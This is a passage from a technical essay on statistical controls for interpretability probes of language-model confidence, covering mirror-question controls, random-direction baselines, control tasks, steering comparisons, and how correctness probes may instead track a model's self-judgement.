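where the bars mark the opposite statement. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. In one of their examples, a consistent probe gives the original statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and gives the opposite statement 0.11 and 0.89. The index is 0.17. A probe that mostly detects the final word might give 0.90 and 0.10 to the original, and 0.88 and 0.12 to the opposite, for an index of 0.80. If all four probabilities are 0.5, the index is 0.5, so a middling value can simply mean that the probe has found nothing.

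The study also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to test whether the word mattered for its meaning or just as an extra token. The replacement worsened the scores of models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, but not those of models that hadn't. A similar control would suit confidence questions. If inserting a meaningless word changes the scores as much as inverting the question does, the change isn't due to the inversion.

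### When the reversal fails or is only partial

Model B, whose scores were the same for "Is it correct?" and "Is it wrong?", might have had no evidence about its answers. But it might also have assessed them perfectly well and ignored the word "wrong". To allow for this, let $k$ be how well the model takes account of the inversion, so that the mirrored score is $b_i - k e_i$. The two estimates become

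$$\frac{d_i - m_i}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}\,e_i, \qquad \frac{d_i + m_i}{2} = b_i + \frac{1-k}{2}\,e_i$$

With $k = 1$, the model applies the inversion fully and the original formulas hold. With $k = 0$, its answer to the mirrored question doesn't depend on the evidence. Half the difference still ranks the answers correctly, but half the evidence goes into the bias estimate. With $k = -1$, the model treats "wrong" as "correct", and all of the evidence goes into the bias estimate. A failed mirror control therefore doesn't prove that the model has no confidence signal.

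One way to find out is to test the inverted question on obvious cases, such as the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 or an answer borrowed from an unrelated question. Kim and Kang's models gave these borrowed answers low confidence, so they should have been able to call them wrong. If a model's scores don't reverse even on obvious cases, the failure is better evidence of how it handles the question than of its confidence. If they reverse there but not on ordinary answers, bias is a more likely explanation, although the inversion may still be harder for the model when the answer is less obvious.

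A model that understands the inverted prompt may still process it differently from the original. Dong and colleagues trained one probe on activations to predict the replies to "Is this a wise choice?" and another for the version with "unwise". If both probes had detected the word "Yes", their directions should have been similar. If both had detected support for using the tool, the directions should have been nearly opposite, or similar if the replies were recoded. In three Qwen models, the directions were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.03 and +0.06. In Gemma 3 12B, the cosine similarity was −0.34. Perpendicular directions can still give related scores, but a direction chosen with one question may not work with its inverse. If a confidence direction fails to reverse, it's worth fitting a new direction to the inverted prompt before concluding that the original one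 only detected a word.

The bias may also change between prompts. If it is $b_i$ for the direct question and $b_i'$ for the mirrored one, half the difference is $e_i + (b_i - b_i')/2$. A change that is the same for every answer doesn't affect AUROC, but if it varies between answers, some of it will look like evidence. Using several wordings of each question makes the result less likely to depend on any one of them.

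When the scores reverse only partly, the uncertainty in the AUROC matters more than whether it is above or below 0.5. In the simulated example where bias helped correct answers, the AUROC went from 0.77 to 0.40, while a complete reversal would have reached 0.23. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.48 around the 0.40. This interval excludes both 0.5 and 0.23, which is enough to show that the ranking reverses, but not completely. With 25 of each, the interval is about 0.24 to 0.56, so the data would be compatible with anything from an almost complete reversal to no reversal.

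Reporting separate AUROCs for the evidence and bias estimates, each with its own interval, is more informative. The researcher can calculate the intervals by resampling the questions many times, keeping the direct and mirrored scores for each answer together. In the simulated example, the AUROCs would be about 0.76 for the evidence and 0.64 for the bias, which shows that the score contains a real signal and that the bias toward "Yes" also tends to be stronger for correct answers.

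## Random-direction baselines

Projecting activations onto any vector gives each answer a score, and those scores have an AUROC. An AUROC of 0.65 for a direction built from "certain" and "unsure" means little until the researcher knows how often an arbitrary vector does as well. A random-direction baseline measures this by repeating the test with many random unit vectors. Unlike a mirror control, it needs no second prompt, so the researcher can run it on saved activations.

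### Drawing, scoring and ranking

Let $h_i$ be the activation for answer $i$, with $d$ entries, and let $A$ be the AUROC of the tested direction.

1. Draw $d$ independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Together they form a vector $z$.
2. Divide it by its length to get a unit vector, $r = z / \lVert z \rVert$.
3. Score every answer as $r \cdot h_i$ and calculate the AUROC of these scores.
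4. Repeat $K$ times, which gives $A_1, \dots, A_K$.

The p-value locates the tested direction in this distribution:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : A_k \ge A\}}{1 + K}$$

If 24 of 999 random directions do at least as well as the tested one, $p$ is 25/1,000, or 0.025. The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the tested direction itself. If the tested direction were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the $K + 1$ places in a ranking with the $K$ random directions, so it would come first with probability $1/(K+1)$. Without the added 1s, a direction that beat all of ten random ones would get a p-value of 0.

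Drawing each coordinate of a random vector from a normal distribution makes every direction equally likely, whereas drawing it uniformly between −1 and 1 makes directions toward the corners of a cube more likely. Dividing the vector by its length doesn't affect AUROC, but it matters for steering.

The number of random directions limits how small the p-value can be. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) compares its uncertainty directions with three random ones, which can't give a p-value below 0.25. Projecting onto a thousand directions takes one matrix multiplication, so there is little reason to use only three.

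The researcher must treat each random direction the same way as the tested direction, including any choice of sign or layer. If the researcher fixed the sign in advance, the formula works as written. If the researcher would have negated any score with an AUROC below 0.5, each $A_k$ must become the larger of $A_k$ and $1 - A_k$, which roughly doubles the p-value. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness probes, reports the highest AUROC over all layers and picks the layer using the same scores, so a fair baseline for that figure must also use the best layer for each random draw.

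Choices that a published description leaves out can also affect the results. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote 12 versions of one analysis, all consistent with the same published description. Differences between the versions, such as which layers to include and which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the results.

The average AUROC of the random directions is not informative. The vectors $r$ and $-r$ are equally likely, and their AUROCs add up to 1, so the average approaches 0.5 on any dataset, even one where most random directions separate the two groups well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested ten random directions at every layer of six models, on 100 benchmark prompts and 100 real conversations. The AUROCs stayed in narrow bands close to 0.5, while the trained directions reached 0.7 or more. The narrow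 bands support the trained directions if they show how far the AUROCs of individual random directions were from 0.5, but the average would have been close to 0.5 in any case.

### How far chance strays from 0.5

A score that has nothing to do with correctness rarely gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers and no ties, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

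With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of a useless score's AUROC is 0.041, so one useless score in twenty has an AUROC above 0.567. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013. It depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If a model gets 180 of 200 questions right, the standard error is 0.068, compared with 0.041 for an even split of the same total. Testing a very accurate model therefore requires a much larger question set.

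Choosing among layers widens the range further. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the AUROC of an uninformative layer has a standard deviation of about 0.041, so the best of 32 such layers would average 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.041, or about 0.585. If the researcher also picks the sign, the average rises to about 0.60.

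A real model's layers are not independent, because each one makes only a limited change to the residual stream. From published scores for 15 models, Noël estimated that choosing the best layer was like choosing among 4.0 to 44.5 independent layers, depending on the model. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the best of that many uninformative layers would have an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.59.

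A confidence direction at layer 20 usually resembles the one at layer 21. If the researcher draws a new random vector at each layer, the random scores vary more from layer to layer than the real ones, which makes a high maximum more likely for the baseline. Noël tried to correct this by making each layer's random vector correlate at 0.89 with the previous one, as the real directions did. But the real directions also stayed similar across more distant layers, so the random ones still had an advantage. The real directions fell below this baseline in six of seven models, but below a shuffled-label baseline in only three. A simple remedy for a J-lens direction is to draw one random vector at the last layer and carry it back with the same matrices as the word vectors.

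### Why many random directions beat 0.5

More questions shrink the sampling error, but random directions can keep their high AUROCs however many questions there are, even though random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The squared entries of a unit vector with $d$ entries add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the typical cosine between a random vector and a fixed one is $1/\sqrt d$, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out. With 4,096 entries, that is 0.016.

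However, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to everything else too. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. Along a random unit vector, the squared gap between the groups averages $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$, and the variance within them averages $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$, where $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The dimension cancels:

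$$d'^2_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $d'$ is the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, as in signal detection theory. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A random direction therefore separates the groups well when the gap between them is large compared with the total variation.

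That can easily happen because activations are anisotropic, meaning they vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose one direction tracks answer length, and shorter answers are more often correct, so that length alone has an AUROC of 0.76. Suppose also that nothing else in the activations relates to correctness. The table shows how well random directions do in this case with unlimited questions.

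| Share of all variation that lies along the length direction | A quarter of random directions exceed | One in twenty exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Another quarter fall as far below 0.5. In the last row, a direction with an AUROC of 0.73 would have a p-value of about 0.08, even though its AUROC would not fall to 0.5 with more data.

A direction that fails to beat a random-direction baseline may still measure confidence. If confidence accounts for much of the variation in the activations, many random directions will pick it up too. The failure only means that the tested direction's high AUROC is not evidence for that direction in particular.

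### Harder comparisons

A researcher can replace the direction with something more plausible than a plain random vector, or keep the direction and scramble the labels.

| Comparison | What a good result makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| Plain random vectors | That almost any direction would do |
| Vectors matched to the covariance | That following the main lines of variation is enough |
| Test labels shuffled, direction kept | That the AUROC is luck in this sample |
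| Training labels shuffled, probe refitted | That fitting and selection alone produced the result |
| Labels shuffled among answers of similar length | That length explains the result |
| A control task with arbitrary labels | That the probe merely memorized its inputs |
| Random words of similar frequency | That any pair of word lists would do |

**Covariance-matched vectors.** These point mostly along the directions in which activations vary most. To draw one, subtract the average activation $\bar h$ from each activation, multiply each result by its own random normal number $z_i$, and add them up:

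$$w = \sum_i z_i\,(h_i - \bar h)$$

In the example where length accounts for 10% of the variation, a quarter of these vectors would exceed 0.75 in a 4,096-dimensional model, whereas a quarter of plain random vectors would exceed 0.56. If a direction beats these vectors, that is strong evidence that it contains more than the most prominent differences between answers. But the test is too strict for a confidence direction that is itself one of those differences.

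Shuffling the test labels while keeping the direction fixed reproduces the sampling error of 0.041 but does not test for effects of length or topic. Shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe is a more demanding test if the new probe is scored against the real test labels. When the probe is a difference of means and the training set is large, the refitted directions behave like covariance-matched vectors.

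Noël used a similar method on published directions that were meant to show whether a model recognizes an evaluation. Each direction was an average of 204 differences between paired prompts. Noël gave every difference a random sign before averaging:

$$w = \frac{1}{204}\sum_{i=1}^{204} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two prompts in a pair. The random signs remove the consistent contrast that the direction was meant to capture. The measure was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published distances. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published distance corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69, and the scrambled directions averaged 0.72 in one format and 0.70 in the other.

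The test data help explain why. One group contained artificial multiple-choice questions and the other contained real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Almost any direction related to format would separate them to some extent. The random directions in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* stayed near 0.5 on a similar contrast, but that experiment took the sign into account, didn't pick the best layer, and used vectors that didn't follow the variation in the activations.

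Correct and wrong answers to trivia questions are much more alike than these two groups are, so the scrambled directions would probably be worse at telling them apart. The researcher still has to measure how well they do.

**Control tasks.** A flexible probe can succeed by learning the task itself, with little help from how the model organizes its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could get the labels right only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

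| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about the same on the real task, but the neural network could have learned almost any labels. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

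Critics have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for the task is a pure memorizer. It also points out that the task removes a real feature of language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one label in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations already contain the word's identity, which is most of what the control task needs.

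A recent adaptation of these controls to AUROC is better suited to confidence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on the original labels beat this second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

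A control for a correctness probe can use answer length instead of position. The researcher groups answers of similar length, shuffles the labels within each group, and trains a new probe. If the new probe has an AUROC of 0.65 on real test answers and the original has 0.75, length could account for most of the original's improvement over 0.5. Control tasks are of little use for a word direction, because it has no training labels to memorize.

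### Why word directions need random words

A direction that outperforms random vectors is unusual, but it may not be unique, and its label may be wrong. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) fitted a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then fitted a second using only the part of the residual stream perpendicular to the first. The second direction's AUROC was within the margin of error of the first's in three of four instruction-tuned models, and at most 0.020 lower in the fourth. Several directions can therefore pass the same test, and the model may not use any particular one of them.

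For directions built from words, the bigger problem is token-embedding bias. Word vectors share properties that random vectors lack. For example, they may differ systematically with word frequency, and the model's activations have to interact with them to produce any output. A direction made from two words can therefore outperform every random vector for reasons unrelated to certainty.

Suppose activations vary along a direction that reflects how common the words in a passage are. This direction accounts for only 1% of the variation, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.76 because rare topics are harder. Suppose also that "certain" is more common than "unsure", so the difference between their vectors has a cosine of 0.3 with the frequency direction, and that the rest of the difference is unrelated to correctness. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the resulting score has an AUROC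 of 0.74. Only one in twenty plain random vectors would exceed 0.55, and practically none would reach 0.74. A test with 999 random draws would therefore give a p-value of 0.001, even though any other pair of words with the same difference in frequency would do just as well.

The better baseline replaces each anchor word with a random word of similar frequency and vector length and builds the direction the same way. For *U-Space*, each draw would need two random lists as long as the original ones. The p-value formula stays the same. If the real anchors beat 999 such draws, word frequency and other general properties of word vectors are unlikely to explain the result.

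Comparing against random words doesn't rule out biases that come from the anchors' meanings, such as the strangeness implied by "bizarre". Themed word lists can test for some of these biases. For example, if "delightful" minus "awful" predicts correctness as well as "certain" minus "unsure", the score could reflect tone. Testing for a bias toward an answer token such as "Yes" also requires asking the inverted question, because a random vector has no corresponding answer token.

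### Random directions in steering and removal

Steering experiments need random directions as a baseline because almost any sufficiently large change to the activations alters what a model writes. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of what shapes a model's assistant persona, added 50 random directions at each of three layers, matched in strength to real features. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the 50 passed the study's test for having an effect, but none produced the effects that the study linked to the assistant persona. This control works best when an experiment measures a specific outcome, such as the abstention rate, and works poorly when it measures only whether the output changed.

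The random and learned vectors must have the same length, since a longer vector usually has a larger effect whatever its direction. The comparison can still be unfair if activations vary much more along one direction than the other. If their standard deviation is 8 along the learned direction and 0.5 along a random one, adding a vector of length 10 moves the activation by 1.25 standard deviations along the learned direction but by 20 along the random one, far outside the normal range. The random vector might then damage the output, or it might have little effect on later layers. Drawing random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, then scaling them to the same length, reduces this problem. If the steering direction comes from words, vectors for random words are an even better control, since any word's vector tends to make that word more likely in the output.

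Another type of experiment removes a direction by subtracting each activation's projection onto it. Random directions are a very easy comparison for this. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between examples with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, and reported a median ratio of about 2,552 between this effect and that of removing random directions. But on average, only $1/d$ of a random vector's squared length lies along any given direction, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the ratio of 66.3% to 1/4,096 is about 2,700. According to the paper, this baseline measures dimensionality. Removing the direction of a different concept would be a harder test.

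Accuracy after removal is more informative, since removing a random direction can also change answers. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) removed a direction linked to one kind of failure on medical questions. Accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points on 300 questions, while removing any of ten random directions lowered it by at most 2.0 points. The difference is about six questions, and ten draws can't give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the full set of 1,273 questions (p = 0.010), but that p-value tests whether accuracy changed, not whether removing a random direction could have changed it as much.

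### The Confidence Manifold

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make more ambitious use of random directions in *The Confidence Manifold*, which argues that models contain a signal of correctness that their outputs do not express. They trained logistic-regression probes on nine open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes read the activation at the last token of each correct or incorrect answer in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about misconceptions. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for scores from the models' outputs, such as P(True).

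The probes' figures are probably somewhat too high. When Cho and colleagues chose the number of dimensions on separate data, the AUROC fell from 0.94 in the main results to 0.905 for Qwen2-7B, and from 0.84 to 0.788 for GPT-2 Large, though both are still high. Another table in the paper reports scores of 0.75 to 0.94 for linear probes on the same nine models. But the answers came from the dataset, not the model, so the probe was judging statements, which differs from measuring a model's confidence in its own reply.

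The steering experiment used a direction trained on 200 questions and tested on the other 617. Steering Qwen2-7B toward "incorrect" raised its error rate from 56% to 63%, and steering toward "correct" lowered it to 52%, a total difference of 10.9 points before rounding. A random direction changed the error rate by 1.8 points and an "orthogonal" one by 1.6. Neither change was statistically significant, and the paper summarizes this as no effect.

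With error rates near 56% on 617 questions, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The 10.9-point difference is clearly more than noise. But the 95% interval for the random direction's effect runs from about −4 to +7 points, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect from the random direction.

A revised version of the paper lowers the main result to 9.1 points and adds five models. A positive number means steering toward "correct" reduced errors.

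| Model | Learned | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | +9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +10.0 | +2.1 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.4 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The last two columns are nearly the same control. Cho and colleagues define the orthogonal vector as a random vector minus its component along the learned direction. In Qwen2-7B's 3,584 dimensions, that component is typically under 2% of the vector's length, so subtracting it barely changes the vector. The two effects have the same sign in every model, as expected if both vectors came from the same random draw.

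The paper defines "specificity" as the learned effect minus the orthogonal effect, which for Gemma is 2.8 − (−4.5) = 7.3 points. But the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Reversing it would swap the two ends of the steering range, turning −4.5 into +4.5 and Gemma's specificity into −1.7. Gemma's result therefore gives no good evidence that the learned direction is special. The six models together are more convincing, because the learned effect was larger than the random one in all six, which would happen with probability 1/64 if the learned directions were no different from random ones. Testing several hundred random directions on one model would be better, though each direction requires new answers to all the questions.

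The method for marking the steered answers is another weakness. The revised version counts an answer as correct if it shares more words with TruthfulQA's correct answers than with its incorrect ones. Correct answers in this dataset often deny a popular belief, so a direction that made the model more likely to output "no" or "there is no evidence" could lower the measured error rate without improving the model's knowledge. A random direction probably wouldn't have this effect, so the random-direction control doesn't rule out this explanation.

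The comparison with output-based scores has deeper problems, some of which the revised version acknowledges. Models tend to make confident mistakes on TruthfulQA's questions, so scores based on their outputs should do badly on it. On three other datasets, P(True) did about as well as a score from the activations. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2-7B. The activation scores reduce the activations to a few dimensions, then either compare distances to the average correct and average incorrect answer or use a probe.

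| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ (science) | FEVER (fact checking) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training labels | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Distances, labels from the same dataset | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| Probe, labels from TruthfulQA only | – | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Cho and colleagues now limit their claim about the gap to questions that exploit misconceptions. The size of the gap is uncertain even for those questions, since the paper reports an AUROC for P(True) of 0.64 in one table and 0.477 in another for the same model and dataset. Semantic entropy, another of the output scores, measures how much several sampled replies to a question differ in meaning. Its value is the same for a question's correct and incorrect answers, so it is poorly suited to a test built from such pairs.

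The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that the activations hold a general signal that the outputs lack. P(True) used no training labels, yet it beat the probe by 0.14 to 0.31 on every dataset that the probe hadn't trained on. Much of the probe's success on TruthfulQA may therefore come from features specific to that dataset, such as how its incorrect answers are worded. The paper checks for this with paraphrases, but these mostly add an opening such as "The answer is:" and leave the answer's wording unchanged.

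The probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated and accurate text, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

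## What a signal that passes the controls may be tracking

A confidence signal may pass both the mirror control and the random-direction baseline and still give a wrong answer a high score. If a model treats 14 × 14 = 197 as correct, it will answer "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct and "No" when asked whether it is wrong, so its score reverses as a real confidence signal should. A direction that separates the answers the model accepts from those it rejects may also beat every random vector.

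Mirror controls can rule out a preference for a word, and random directions can rule out a lucky choice of vector. A score that passes both could still track the model's own judgment of its answer, the probability of its output, the answer's length, or how hard the question looks to any reader.

### Correctness and self-judgement

A model's judgement of its own answers often agrees with the facts, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers could learn to detect either correctness or the model's self-judgement. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu separates the two by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct.

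| Group | Example | Model's verdict | Score that tracks correctness | Score that tracks self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 × 14 = 196 | Right | High | High |
| B | 14 × 14 = 196 | Wrong | High | Low |
| C | 14 × 14 = 197 | Right | Low | High |
| D | 14 × 14 = 197 | Wrong | Low | Low |

Only the conflict groups, B and C, can distinguish the two explanations. A correctness signal ranks correct answers that the model rejected (B) above wrong answers that it endorsed (C), and a self-judgement signal does the opposite.

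Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a film character. Each model answered each question eight times. If it gave at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu drew one of each and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. Lu took the activations from the last token of each answer, before the question about belief.

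If $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ are the average activations of the four groups, the three directions are

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\bigr]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\bigr]$$

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing endorsed answers with rejected ones that are equally correct. The correctness direction comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones that received the same verdict. The mixed direction is the sum of the two.

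For example, suppose activations have two entries. The first averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second averages 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for answers it rejects. The group averages are then (1, 2) for right and endorsed answers, (1, −2) for right but rejected, (−1, 2) for wrong but endorsed, and (−1, −2) for wrong and rejected. The mixed direction is (2, 4). On it, the right but rejected answers score 2 − 8 = −6 and the wrong but endorsed ones score −2 + 8 = 6. The mixed direction ranks these conflict answers in the wrong order because the model's verdict affects the activations more than correctness does.

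This happened even when Lu built the direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Lu fitted the direction on one subject and tested it on conflict answers from the other. The wrong but endorsed answers tended to score higher in all eight combinations of model and subject, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that ordering.

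The next table shows the same test for the two separate directions. Each figure is an average over the layers 40% to 80% of the way through the model, so it doesn't depend on picking the best layer.

| Model | Self-judgement: maths to films | Self-judgement: films to maths | Correctness: maths to films | Correctness: films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
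| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdict in every case, while the correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness in every case. Among conflict answers, the model rejected every right answer and accepted every wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.222 for correctness is equivalent to 0.778 for self-judgement. The correctness direction was therefore also mostly tracking the model's verdict.

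One possible reason is that the grouping uses only the model's yes-or-no verdict and ignores its probability. If the model endorses right answers with 99% probability and wrong ones with 80%, both count as endorsed, but the difference between their activations still contains a difference in self-judgement. Matching right and wrong answers on the probability of endorsement would test this.

The activations may still contain some information about correctness. A regression on all four groups compared answers to the same question. Right answers scored higher on the correctness direction, even after accounting for the verdict. The coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for the verdict.

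A score that only repeated the model's verdict could still have a fairly high AUROC. OLMo endorsed 375 of its 508 right answers about films and 116 of its 508 wrong ones, so the verdict alone has an AUROC of 0.755.

### Why the controls miss the difference

Lu replaced the two directions with 100 pairs of random vectors of comparable length. The test statistic was the self-judgement direction's AUROC for the verdict minus the correctness direction's AUROC for correctness. The statistic ranged from 0.138 to 0.761 for the real directions, while 95% of the random pairs fell between about −0.08 and 0.09. Shuffling the labels before fitting the directions gave a wider range, up to about 0.15 on either side of zero. The statistic for the real directions was higher than in all 100 draws every time, giving a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 draws.

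The statistic is largest when both directions follow the verdict, although it looks like a contrast between two signals. For Llama's transfer from mathematics to films, 0.823 − 0.222 equals 0.823 + 0.778 − 1. These controls therefore show that the fitted directions follow self-judgement far more than arbitrary ones do, but they don't show whether a separate correctness signal exists.

The self-judgement result also held when the answer labels were swapped, so that "X" meant correct in one prompt and incorrect in the other. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the two versions of the verdict had correlations of 0.917 to 0.975 after recoding. When the two were averaged, the statistic stayed positive in all 16 tests. Its confidence interval included zero in four of them, where the sample contained only 4 or 13 correct answers that the model had rejected.

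A mirror control can't separate self-judgement from correctness because both predict the same reversal. Let $o_i$ be +1 if answer $i$ is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let $s_i$ be +1 if the model endorses it and −1 if it doesn't. With a bias $b_i$ and a signal of strength $c$, the scores are

| What the signal tracks | "Is it correct?" | "Is it wrong?" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | $b_i + c\,o_i$ | $b_i - c\,o_i$ |
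| Self-judgement | $b_i + c\,s_i$ | $b_i - c\,s_i$ |

Inverting the question changes what "Yes" means but doesn't change the answer or the model's opinion of it. Further rewordings have the same limitation. The researcher needs answers for which $o_i$ and $s_i$ differ, and an answer key to find them.

A signal that tracks the model's judgement of its own answers suits someone who wants to measure the model's confidence, since confidence is that judgement, even when it is wrong. It is a problem for someone who hopes to detect errors that the model doesn't notice. Lu adds that the judgement may reflect familiarity or fluency, or a willingness to endorse an answer, much like the commitment that Kumaran found in stated confidence.

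The conflict answers also come only from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and only from pairs with two confident verdicts. For OLMo on mathematics, 362 of 1,584 pairs met that condition. The sample therefore can't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and some judged their own answers poorly. Llama rejected 67% of its correct film answers in the sample, which may partly reflect a tendency to say "No". Lu swapped the answer labels only on MMLU and TruthfulQA, so the directions still come from Yes/No verdicts.

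A system that relies on a model's verdicts needs a signal of whether each verdict is right, which is a separate target. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judge computer programs, then tried to predict which verdicts were right. A good score for this purpose is high when $o_i s_i$ is +1, meaning the model accepted a working program or rejected a broken one. This product cancels out of both of Lu's separate directions.

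Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the activation that controls the verdict. They replaced a small part of one program's activation with the same part of another's, and trained the choice of that part until the first program's verdict changed to match the second's. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on that part and tested on a different programming language had an AUROC 0.09 higher than that of the verdict's own probability. The advantage wasn't consistent for gpt-oss or when the benchmark changed.

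### Output probability

A probe might also pick up information already available in the output probabilities. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured this overlap in 14 models from six families. The probes predicted the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation between probe score and loss (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

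The control is a partial correlation. Carmichael ranks the tokens on every variable, uses regression to remove what the control variables can predict from both the probe score and the loss, and correlates what is left. With a single control $c$, the correlation between score $s$ and loss $\ell$ becomes

$$\rho_{s\ell \mid c} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

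If the score and the loss correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at −0.6 with output probability, their partial correlation controlling for output probability is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 with the standard controls, and to 0.211 when Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the output. A stricter test also controlled for the predictions of a small neural network trained on the last layer's activations. A correlation of 0.140 remained, so a middle layer contained some information that this network didn't recover from the last layer.

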